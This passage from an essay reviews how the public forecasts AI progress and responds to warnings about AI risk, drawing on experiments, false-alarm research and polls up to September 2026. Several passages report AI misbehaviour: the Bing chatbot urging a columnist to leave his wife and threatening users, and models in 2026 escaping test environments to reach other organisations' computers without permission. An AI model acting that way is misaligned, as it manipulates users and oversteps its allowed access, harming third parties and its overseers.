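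Lay people are still poor forecasters. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did much worse than the specialists and superforecasters, and their typical score would have ranked near the bottom 3 per cent of participants. But their errors on AI run in both directions, whereas exponential growth bias alone would push them all in one.

### Rodney Brooks and the iPod

In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), the roboticist Rodney Brooks warns against "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential trends will continue. He gives the example of the iPod, whose memory doubled roughly every year until 2007, when a $400 model had 160 gigabytes. If that trend had continued, $400 would have bought 160,000 gigabytes in 2017, but the most memory available in an iPhone that year was 256 gigabytes. Brooks argues that exponentials stop when they hit a physical limit or when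 nobody has a reason to pay for more, and that some advances in AI were single breakthroughs rather than part of a trend.

An extrapolator can answer that Brooks chose the wrong curve. Memory kept getting cheaper after 2007, but people had room for all their songs and then began streaming them. To make the same argument about AI, one would have to explain why customers would stop wanting more capable systems, and revenue growth suggests that they haven't yet. Extrapolators can also point to one of Brooks's own cautious forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major American city before 2032, but in June 2024 Waymo opened a service that appears to fit this description to everyone in San Francisco.

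But this defense of the AI trend relies on a claim about demand instead of the curve, which concedes Brooks's main point. Brooks was also right that the car companies promising self-driving cars everywhere by about 2020 were much too optimistic.

### How far ahead to trust a trend

A trend deserves the most trust when it is measurable, has already lasted through many doublings, and has a cause the forecaster can check. Solar costs and transistor counts met these conditions. Airliner speed met the first, but by the 1960s each further increase cost more than passengers would pay.

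The length of a trend's record limits how far ahead we can usefully extrapolate. In Farmer and Lafond's formula, uncertainty about the true trend accounts for half the variance in forecast error when a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back. AI's time horizon has a record of about seven years, so that share would be half in a forecast for 2033 and less than a quarter in one for 2028. Those figures are optimistic because the formula doesn't account for ceilings on progress.

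To find a trend's limit before growth slows, a forecaster has to look at what drives the growth. Cottier and colleagues (2024) estimated that the cost of training the most advanced models had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and would pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, a single training run would cost about $80 billion in 2032 and $1.1 trillion in 2035, roughly 1 per cent of the world's current yearly output. Spending growth therefore has to slow by about the mid-2030s unless AI makes the world much richer first. Capability could still keep growing if researchers find cheaper methods, but rapidly rising spending would no longer drive that growth.

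Someone who expects AI's measured abilities to stop improving in the next year or two, though, needs a specific reason. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to decide in advance which events would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours in November 2026. If projects of several weeks correspond to a horizon of 80 working hours, AI would reach that point about six months later at the recent pace of improvement, or about eleven months later at the older pace.

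## How a warning becomes belief and action

Very few people will ever check how long AI's time-horizon trend has lasted or what drives it, so when most people hear a warning about AI, they mostly have to decide whom to believe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that lots of people "believe what their friends believe". Research on elections in the 1940s similarly found that voters took their cue mainly from conversations with respected people in their own community.

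Relying on others is usually sensible. A patient, for example, can't repeat a drug trial before taking the drug. But this reliance means a warning can fail for reasons unrelated to how well people extrapolate. They may miss the warning, distrust its source, or see that nobody else is worried. Even people who believe a warning may not know what to do.

### Noticing a warning

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. It said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Newspapers around the world covered it, but Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a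 teenager who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, were suing OpenAI.

Search data is a weak measure of whether people noticed the statement, because someone who has just read an article about it has little reason to look it up. In polls that the same researchers cite, about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. But when people name the most important problems, they put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. So the warning probably reached many people who then turned their attention to other things.

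People who notice a warning often check with others before they react, which disaster researchers call milling. According to PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk*, survivors of the attacks of 11 September 2001 waited six minutes on average before they started to leave the towers, and some waited half an hour. About 1,000 people first shut down their computers or finished other office jobs. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, attributes the delay to "normalcy bias", the belief that life will go on as usual. That may explain why people stopped to shut down their computers, but asking a colleague what has happened is a good way to find out, even if the delay later turns out to have mattered.

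### When the warning comes from the seller

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, and readers could reasonably see this either as an admission against their own interests or as a way to promote their products. People believe a carmaker that admits its brakes fail, because the admission will hurt its sales, but they suspect it of advertising when it says its new model is almost too fast to be legal.

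Psychologists have shown that people consider whether an argument serves the speaker's own interest. In 1966 Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams had people read an argument about the power of the courts, which they attributed either to a prosecutor or to a convicted criminal. The criminal convinced hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was very persuasive when he argued for stronger ones, against his own interest.

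An invented example shows how much the motive matters. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is dangerous. An independent scientist would warn 80 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous and 10 per cent of the time if it were safe, so the scientist's warning should raise the reader's estimate to 47 per cent. A company would also warn 80 per cent of the time if AI were dangerous, but 60 per cent of the time if it were safe, because warnings attract attention and investors. The company's warning should raise the estimate only to 13 per cent, even if the company knows as much as the scientist.

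Critics of the statement thought the signers stood to gain a lot from it. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, objected that AI companies want to profit from bringing people fire and also "be trusted as the firefighters". They thought the regulations these companies had proposed would strengthen the companies' own position. They also argued that anyone who believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. In their view, since the companies had not done this, most signers presumably thought the danger was some way off, in which case harms that AI was already causing deserved priority. A critic in The Wire Science asked why "Dr Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that talking about a hypothetical threat demands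 less of a company than repairing present harm.

In *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*, Cerf and Waytz think warnings about AI draw attention away from people, who in their view are still more likely than machines to start a nuclear war or spread false news. They also mention the cynical view that the warnings are good publicity, but that is not their complaint.

The fact that AI companies keep building the technology doesn't prove that their executives' warnings are insincere. An executive may sincerely think AI is dangerous but also think that stopping alone would achieve nothing, because rivals would build it anyway. This belief is convenient for someone with shares in the company, but it isn't absurd. The argument from the companies' behaviour also doesn't apply to the many signers who worked at universities and didn't run AI companies.

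PauseAI makes this second point. It also says that AI companies were almost completely silent about the risks until May 2023, which isn't quite right. In February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. This warning is better evidence against the advertising theory than silence would have been, because Altman had no AI product to sell at the time, although he would soon be raising money for one.

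Some people have clearly been willing to lose money to warn about AI. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but much weaker evidence that he was right, because people have also given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs.

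Other critics see the warnings as the latest "technopanic", in which alarm about a new technology is out of proportion to the harm. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes most restrictions on new technology, argued this about fears of the internet in 2013. The psychologist Amy Orben has described how such worries recur with each new medium. In 1941, for example, a researcher judged that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema.

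Lists of technopanics leave out the warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos and leaded petrol. In a 2013 report for the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that people had cited as false alarms about health or the environment. They concluded that regulators had overreacted to something harmless in only four. In many of the others, the risk was real or scientists were still arguing about it. The review can't show how often warnings in general are right, because it covered only cases already cited as false alarms. But it suggests that past warnings were wrong less often than people assume when they dismiss a new one with "they said that about everything".

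*Big bang, low bar* tries to avoid the question of motives. It answers a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, and argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. On this view, we can take the risk seriously without trusting Altman. But we still need some idea of how improbable the disaster is, and most people can only get that from somebody else.

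### The smoke-filled room

People also judge a danger by how others react to it. In the experiment Yudkowsky described in 2008, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked male students at Columbia University to fill in a questionnaire in a small room. Smoke then began to enter through a wall vent. The researchers watched through a one-way mirror and ended the session if nobody had reported the smoke within six minutes.

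| Who was in the room | Number of sessions | Sessions in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 75% |
| Three students | 8 | 38% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 10% |

If students in threes had behaved as they did alone, at least one would have reported the smoke in 98 per cent of sessions (1 − 0.25³). Instead, most groups sat coughing and waving the smoke away from their questionnaires. Students who had not reported the smoke said afterwards that they had taken it for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" that would make them answer honestly.

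Latané and Darley thought that each student had looked at the others, seen calm faces and concluded there was no emergency. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Everyone is privately uneasy, but each person hides it and assumes the others are as calm as they look.

The last two rows of the table are based on 18 sessions, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Later research supports the general finding, though the effect is less dramatic. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined studies with more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of bystanders made a person moderately less likely to help. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies.

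Outside the laboratory, people in crowds can be much more likely to help. The podcast Skeptoid quotes a study that found "intervention is the norm in actual aggressive conflicts". Researchers watched security-camera footage of 219 public disputes in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and someone stepped in about nine times out of ten. Someone was more likely to help when more people were present. Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior* describes the study as the first large-scale test of the bystander effect in real life.

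Both findings can be true. If each of ten bystanders has only a 20 per cent chance of stepping in, the chance that at least one will is 89 per cent, which is higher than the 75 per cent for a student alone with the smoke. But that doesn't explain why three students together were less likely to act than one alone. The most likely reason is that anybody can recognise a fist fight, whereas the smoke might have been steam. Evidence about AI is more like the smoke, because even specialists disagree about what it means.

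### Does AI need a fire alarm?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky used the experiment to explain why people were not acting on the risks of AI. He noted that smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. Yet people who sit through the smoke will leave when they hear an alarm. He argued that this is because an alarm creates common knowledge. Everyone knows about it and knows that everyone else does too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

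Yudkowsky argued that people who put off work on AI safety until the danger is obvious are waiting for a signal that won't arrive, because even people close to a breakthrough may not see it coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for 50 years, and two years later the brothers flew. Borrowing an example from Stuart Russell, Yudkowsky said that if we knew aliens would land in 30 years, we would start preparing today. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, quotes his conclusion that those who wait will "not act at all until after it's essentially over, in the average case".

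Katja Grace (2021), who has led several of the surveys of AI researchers, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by unconcerned actors stayed in their seats even though a fire alarm was also ringing. All ten people who died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop in Manchester had been in the restaurant, where some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving. Grace thinks alarms instead get people out by waking them up, making an unbearable noise, and letting a university or employer order everyone outside.

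Grace accepts that people hide their fear to avoid embarrassment, but thinks this only slows their response. In an ordinary group, someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, a second person sniffs, and a third gets up to look. Societies have responded to several dangers in this way, without a single decisive event. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences found strong support for the theory that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, and several countries banned some uses of them. Biologists agreed on limits to genetic engineering after a few of them had spent some time raising concerns with their colleagues.

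That process takes time. Scientists proposed the ozone theory in 1974, and governments signed the treaty that phased out the chemicals in 1987. If people have 13 years to respond to AI, the gradual escalation Grace describes may be enough. If AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable in two years, Yudkowsky's pessimism looks more reasonable, whichever of them is right about fire alarms.

The reaction to Microsoft's Bing chatbot fits Grace's account better. In February 2023 the chatbot told a *New York Times* columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, written soon afterwards, describes two sceptics who partly changed their minds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus still doubted that such systems were really intelligent, but had become more worried because companies were rushing to release them. The economist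 Russ Roberts, who had been highly sceptical, seemed largely persuaded after interviewing someone about the danger on his podcast. This evidence comes from two podcast conversations rather than a survey, as the essay acknowledges. Microsoft's response was modest, as it limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot online.

Later incidents also had uneven effects on people. The reports about Adam Raine seem to have led people to look for information on AI regulation when years of warnings about extinction had not, but those people were presumably thinking about children and chatbots. After Grok praised Hitler in 2025, most of its users kept using it.

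An event can alarm people even if it reveals little new. Before October 1957, most Americans vaguely knew that the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles. The launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, frightened them anyway, and within two years Congress had passed a major education act and tripled the budget of the National Science Foundation. But the alarm made the United States speed up, and a government shaken by an AI accident might likewise decide it must build more powerful AI before a rival does.

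On the website for their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares now answer "Maybe" to the question "Will there be warning shots?" and say that we must prepare now to make use of them. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA's engineers could work out what had gone wrong because they nearly had a working spacecraft. Grace also stresses preparation. People install fire alarms and agree on evacuation rules on a quiet day, when nobody has to look frightened. Governments could likewise decide in advance what they will do if an AI test result crosses some line.

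### Crying wolf

If people underestimate AI, as Meikle argues, it may seem best to err on the side of warning them too often. On this view, a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed danger. PauseAI argues that a 1 per cent chance of all 8 billion people dying should count as much as the certain death of 80 million.

In general, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the disaster times the loss is greater than the cost of the precaution. That rule leaves out how a false alarm affects people's response to the next warning. Suppose 80 per cent of people respond to a first warning, and after each false alarm a fixed share of those who still respond stop doing so. One forecaster gives nine false alarms before the real warning. A more cautious forecaster has a 30 per cent chance of missing the disaster, but otherwise gives only two false alarms before the real warning. The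 table shows the expected share of people who respond when the disaster comes.

| Share put off by each false alarm | Ten warnings, never misses | Three warnings, 30% chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73% | 55% |
| 5% | 50% | 51% |

If false alarms do little damage to trust, someone who warns often saves far more people than someone who warns rarely. When the damage reaches 5 per cent, that advantage disappears. The benefit of frequent warnings therefore depends heavily on how people actually respond to false alarms.

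The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes, because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false and the rate varies from place to place. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) studied tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where recent warnings had more often been false. Where the false-alarm rate was higher by a typical amount (one standard deviation), tornadoes killed 12 to 29 per cent more people. Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to say they had taken shelter or other precautions.

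JungKyu Lim and colleagues (2019) came to the opposite conclusion. In four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, a county's false-alarm rate did not predict whether people would take protective action. People had little idea of the local rate and thought warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that hurricane false alarms mostly did not affect coastal residents' next decision about whether to evacuate. I would put more weight on Simmons and Sutter's data on deaths, because surveys measure what people say they would do. But Simmons and Sutter could not observe why anyone failed to take shelter.

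In a laboratory experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. They trusted the advice less, and followed it less often, when it had produced many more false alarms. Adding the probability of frost to the advice improved their decisions more than a modest cut in false alarms did. People who warn about AI could also give probabilities, and many do. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast wasn't a false alarm, although some listeners will remember it as one.

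Warnings about AI differ from tornado warnings in two ways. First, a tornado warning expires within the hour, so everyone learns whether it was false. A warning that AI might one day escape control can remain unresolved for decades, and it can't clearly be proved wrong unless it gives a date. Second, a family that shelters in the basement loses half an hour, but some responses to AI would require much greater sacrifices. In 1976, as a precaution against a swine flu epidemic that never came, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and roughly one in 100,000 of them developed a paralysing illness as a result.

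The case for warning too often is therefore strong when the proposed response is a small burden, such as requiring companies to report dangerous test results. It is weaker when the response is a long halt to AI development, which could delay new medicines. Either way, there must first be some evidence that the danger is real, because otherwise multiplying its probability by 8 billion deaths would justify almost any sacrifice to prevent almost any imaginable doomsday.

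### What messages about AI risk change

Many critics of extinction warnings fear that the warnings distract people from the harm AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in the three experiments with 10,800 people that Neuroscience News reported. Participants in the United States and Britain read five news items on one topic, which was either AI as a threat to humanity, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The table shows how the answers of people who read about extinction differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

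| Belief | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI could cause present-day harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Present-day harms are likely | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Present-day harms would be serious | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction stories made people slightly more worried about catastrophe, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, or about 6 per cent of its range. Only the −0.42 result in Study 2 supports the idea of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in Study 3, which had 4,800 participants.

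This is good evidence that a reader can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, which have limited space and time and which the critics were also complaining about. *Attention on existential risk from AI* examines what happened outside experiments and argues that attention to extinction has probably not reduced attention to present harms.

A message can change people's beliefs without leading them to act. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the best and worst of four messages from a pool of 18. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst of six themes for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to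 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the worst message would still move some people or whether the best would move many. The ranking seems more likely to reflect people responding to dangers they can picture than a dislike of thinking about death. That dislike can't fully explain the ranking, since messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, and the stories about children that upset people most were about suicides.

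### More information, more agreement?

People who issue warnings often assume that the public would agree with them if it knew more. Science communication researchers call this assumption the deficit model, because it attributes disagreement to a lack of knowledge.

The best-known evidence against the deficit model comes from the legal scholar Dan Kahan. In 2012 he and his colleagues tested the scientific knowledge and numeracy of 1,540 American adults and asked how worried they were about climate change. If the deficit model were right, the highest scorers should have been the most worried, but they were very slightly less worried than the rest. Higher scores went with a little more concern among people with egalitarian values and with less concern among people who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

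Kahan's explanation is that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose them friends, so people have good reason to hold their group's view, and clever people are better at defending it. In a later experiment with 1,111 people, Kahan and colleagues used a table of figures much like the one Hemesath and Tepe used for AI. The most numerate participants were the most divided over what the table showed about gun control. Attempts to repeat that result have had mixed success.

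Information can influence people even on a divisive subject. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues told people in 27 countries that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Among more than 10,000 participants, belief in climate change and worry about it rose slightly, but support for public action did not.

The deficit model may still suit AI better than climate change, because fewer people have taken sides on AI. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* makes this point and warns that forceful, certain-sounding arguments could turn AI into another partisan issue. Some evidence also links knowledge with concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI experts who knew least about AI safety research were also the least worried about catastrophe. But people who are already worried have more reason to read that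 research, so the knowledge may not have caused the concern.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke and then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. Of about 180 attendees, 89 estimated both before and after the event how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies carried on largely unimpeded.

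| Earlier knowledge of the subject | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The average for the whole group rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, though 61 per cent of people did not change their answer. Newcomers moved the most, as the deficit model predicts, but people who already knew a lot had not started out more worried than newcomers. The study had no control group, its audience had chosen to attend a talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. The study shows that an hour of discussion can sway interested people for at least a few minutes.

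### From belief to action

Putting people in the story can make a distant danger easier to picture. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an AI system that helps people write about their own lives after some event. They tested it on two subjects unrelated to AI risk. In an experiment with 1,007 Americans, the stories were about waiting 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to science funding. In another, with 894 participants, they were about a cyberattack on satellites. Some participants instead read a story by an expert, and others used the system to write about something irrelevant.

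Participants who wrote about their own lives felt both dangers were closer than did those who read the expert's story, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy support was much less consistent, at 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. This means a random writer would support action more than a random reader about 55 per cent of the time for science funding and 65 per cent for satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less partisan, which would fit Kahan's account. But they also measured support with different questions in the two experiments.

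Fear can help too. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers on frightening messages, mostly about health, with more than 27,000 participants. The messages had a small to moderate effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (0.29 standard deviations), and a larger one when they also told people they could do something about the danger. A doctor who warns a smoker about cancer can add that quitting lowers the risk. It is less clear what most people should do about superintelligence, and several people whom Meier and colleagues interviewed had stopped thinking about AI's risks because they felt powerless.

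Even a warning that people understand and take personally may not lead to political action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as a political issue. Participants often thought it was their own responsibility to retrain.

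## How the public has responded to warnings about AI

Technologists who think the public can't see where AI is going usually also expect the public to ignore their warnings. But the philosopher Stefan Schubert, writing about disasters in general, argued in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) that people who predict the future often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a catastrophe. He called this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecaster assumes that everybody else will sleepwalk into disaster. Karl Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution. In the 1990s many people feared that computers would fail on 1 January 2000, but programmers spent years fixing them.

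He thought it had two main causes. It is easier to extend a trend than to work out what people will do to stop it, and people confuse predictions with warnings. Someone who says that a city will run out of water may expect that to happen, or may only mean that it will happen unless the city fixes its pipes. The blunt prediction can be more effective, because people who hear "unless we act" tend to assume that somebody will act.

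If Schubert is right, technologists who expect the public to ignore AI may be making an extrapolation error of their own. They assume that few people will pay attention in future because few did in the past.

Schubert didn't claim that societies always wake up in time. He thought they were more likely to sleepwalk if:

- the catastrophe comes too fast for people to react
- nobody can be sure that it will happen, or those who could act can't easily observe it
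- people can see it coming, but voters care more about immediate problems
- conflict gets in the way, or each country or company leaves the effort to others
- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed

Schubert cited the 2008 financial crisis as a danger that was hard to observe, and thought human-level AI might be another. One reader of the essay objected that anyone can list averted disasters, and someone else can list disasters that happened despite warnings. Without a representative sample of predictions, we can't tell how common sleepwalk bias is. But we can check how people have responded to warnings about AI so far.

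### Opinion before September 2026

Small changes in wording can move a poll result by 20 points or more, so the safest way to measure a change in opinion is to compare answers to the same question. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in November 2021 (when the wording was slightly different) and 38 per cent in December 2022, then rose to 52 per cent by August 2023. It has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since, and was 52 per cent in June 2026.

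The jump came soon after ChatGPT launched, in the same months as the first widely reported warnings of extinction. Pew's figures therefore can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of hearing about its dangers.

Concern then stopped rising while AI kept improving. Between August 2023 and June 2026, AI's time horizon grew about 30-fold, even if we assume the older doubling time of seven months. People who had foreseen this in 2023 would have had no reason to become more concerned, but many people had not foreseen it. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,397 American adults that March, 51 per cent said AI was developing faster than they had expected and 8 per cent said slower. People may misremember what they expected, but this is some of the most direct evidence that the public underestimated AI's progress.

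Pew's question can also miss changes in how strongly people feel, because someone who goes from slightly worried to terrified gives the same answer both times. Answers to questions about specific harms did become more pessimistic. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent, and the share who expected it to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent.

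Fear of extinction, by contrast, declined until late 2024 and then seemed to rise. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov (2023) put the figure at 43 per cent that November, and MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports 36 per cent for late 2024. YouGov (2025) then found a rise from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June, only slightly more than chance differences between samples could produce.

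Concern about extinction was a little lower in mid-2025 than two years earlier, although AI was far more capable. However, the 2023 figure may be too high. According to YouGov, the question was the last of three in the survey, and earlier questions can make people anxious. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. One person might be very concerned about a 1 per cent chance of extinction because extinction would be so terrible, while another might say they were not concerned because 1 per cent sounds small.

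Even people who worried about extinction often worried more about something else. In April 2023, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. In March 2026, 41 per cent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, while 83 per cent were concerned about technology's effect on privacy and 84 per cent about its effect on misinformation, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. The question about the end of the human race didn't mention AI by name, so the 41 per cent can't be added to the earlier series.

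Experts have generally been less worried than the public. When Pew surveyed both in 2024, 51 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15 per cent of AI experts. The Next Web (2026) reports that 73 per cent of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23 per cent of the public. The experts may know more about AI, but many also earn their living from it.

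Researchers' and the public's views on extinction are harder to compare. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median AI researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Most polls of the public ask how people feel, not what probability they would give. A researcher who says 5 per cent and a nurse who says she is very concerned might have the same view of the risk.

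Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, 34 per cent of adults in the median country were more concerned than excited about AI. The share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50 per cent, and lowest in South Korea, at 16 per cent. South Koreans have experienced a lot of fast technological change, so an inability to imagine it is unlikely to explain their low level of concern.

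British opinion has been closer to American opinion. YouGov (2023) reported a 10-point increase in the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival, the first sudden rise in six years of asking. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that six in ten people in the UK expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. Nearly as many agreed with a 2025 prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. People who accept that forecast are not assuming that AI will stay as it is.

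### The warnings of September 2026

That summer, Americans had already heard that AI models had broken out of their test environments and gained access to other organisations' computers without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic announced the incidents about a week apart, and both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards.

On Tuesday 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that some of the people developing AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and insisted that these fears were not a "marketing stunt". According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million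 people overnight.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems follow human intentions. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That Wednesday, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

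On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, and asked other companies to do the same. Rivals quickly endorsed the essay, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to slow down and let in outside evaluators.

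The endorsements were less sweeping than they sounded. Altman said AI would continue to improve rapidly, though more slowly than it otherwise could. ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Musk also had a commercial connection to Anthropic, which was a major customer of his data centres.

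Responding on 13 September, President Donald Trump accepted that the government could set some limits, but said that "negative forces" were raising the subject and "bringing up things that won't happen". He mainly argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China, because "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Republican House Speaker, wanted some safety measures and a meeting with industry leaders, but added that "we don't need everybody to panic right now", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

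### What people told pollsters afterwards

The same day, the research company Public First began an online poll of 2,064 American adults for Politico. Asked how great the risk was that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 17 per cent said it was "almost certain", 20 per cent called it significant and 26 per cent called it moderate, a total of 63 per cent (Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). Another 22 per cent saw a very small risk or none (Landymore, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, 2026).

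About half thought that AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. This is striking, given that critics have said for years that companies talk about doomsday to make their products sound powerful. But people had some reason to think the warnings were sincere, since Coxon had just given up his job and Amodei was asking for rules that would restrict his own company.

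CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported a poll in which most Americans were worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development but not stop it, and they were hopeful about scientific advances from AI.

In Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In 2025, 43 per cent told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Most of the difference could come from the wording, since a person can easily believe that AI "could potentially threaten" human survival without being concerned that it "will cause the end of the human race".

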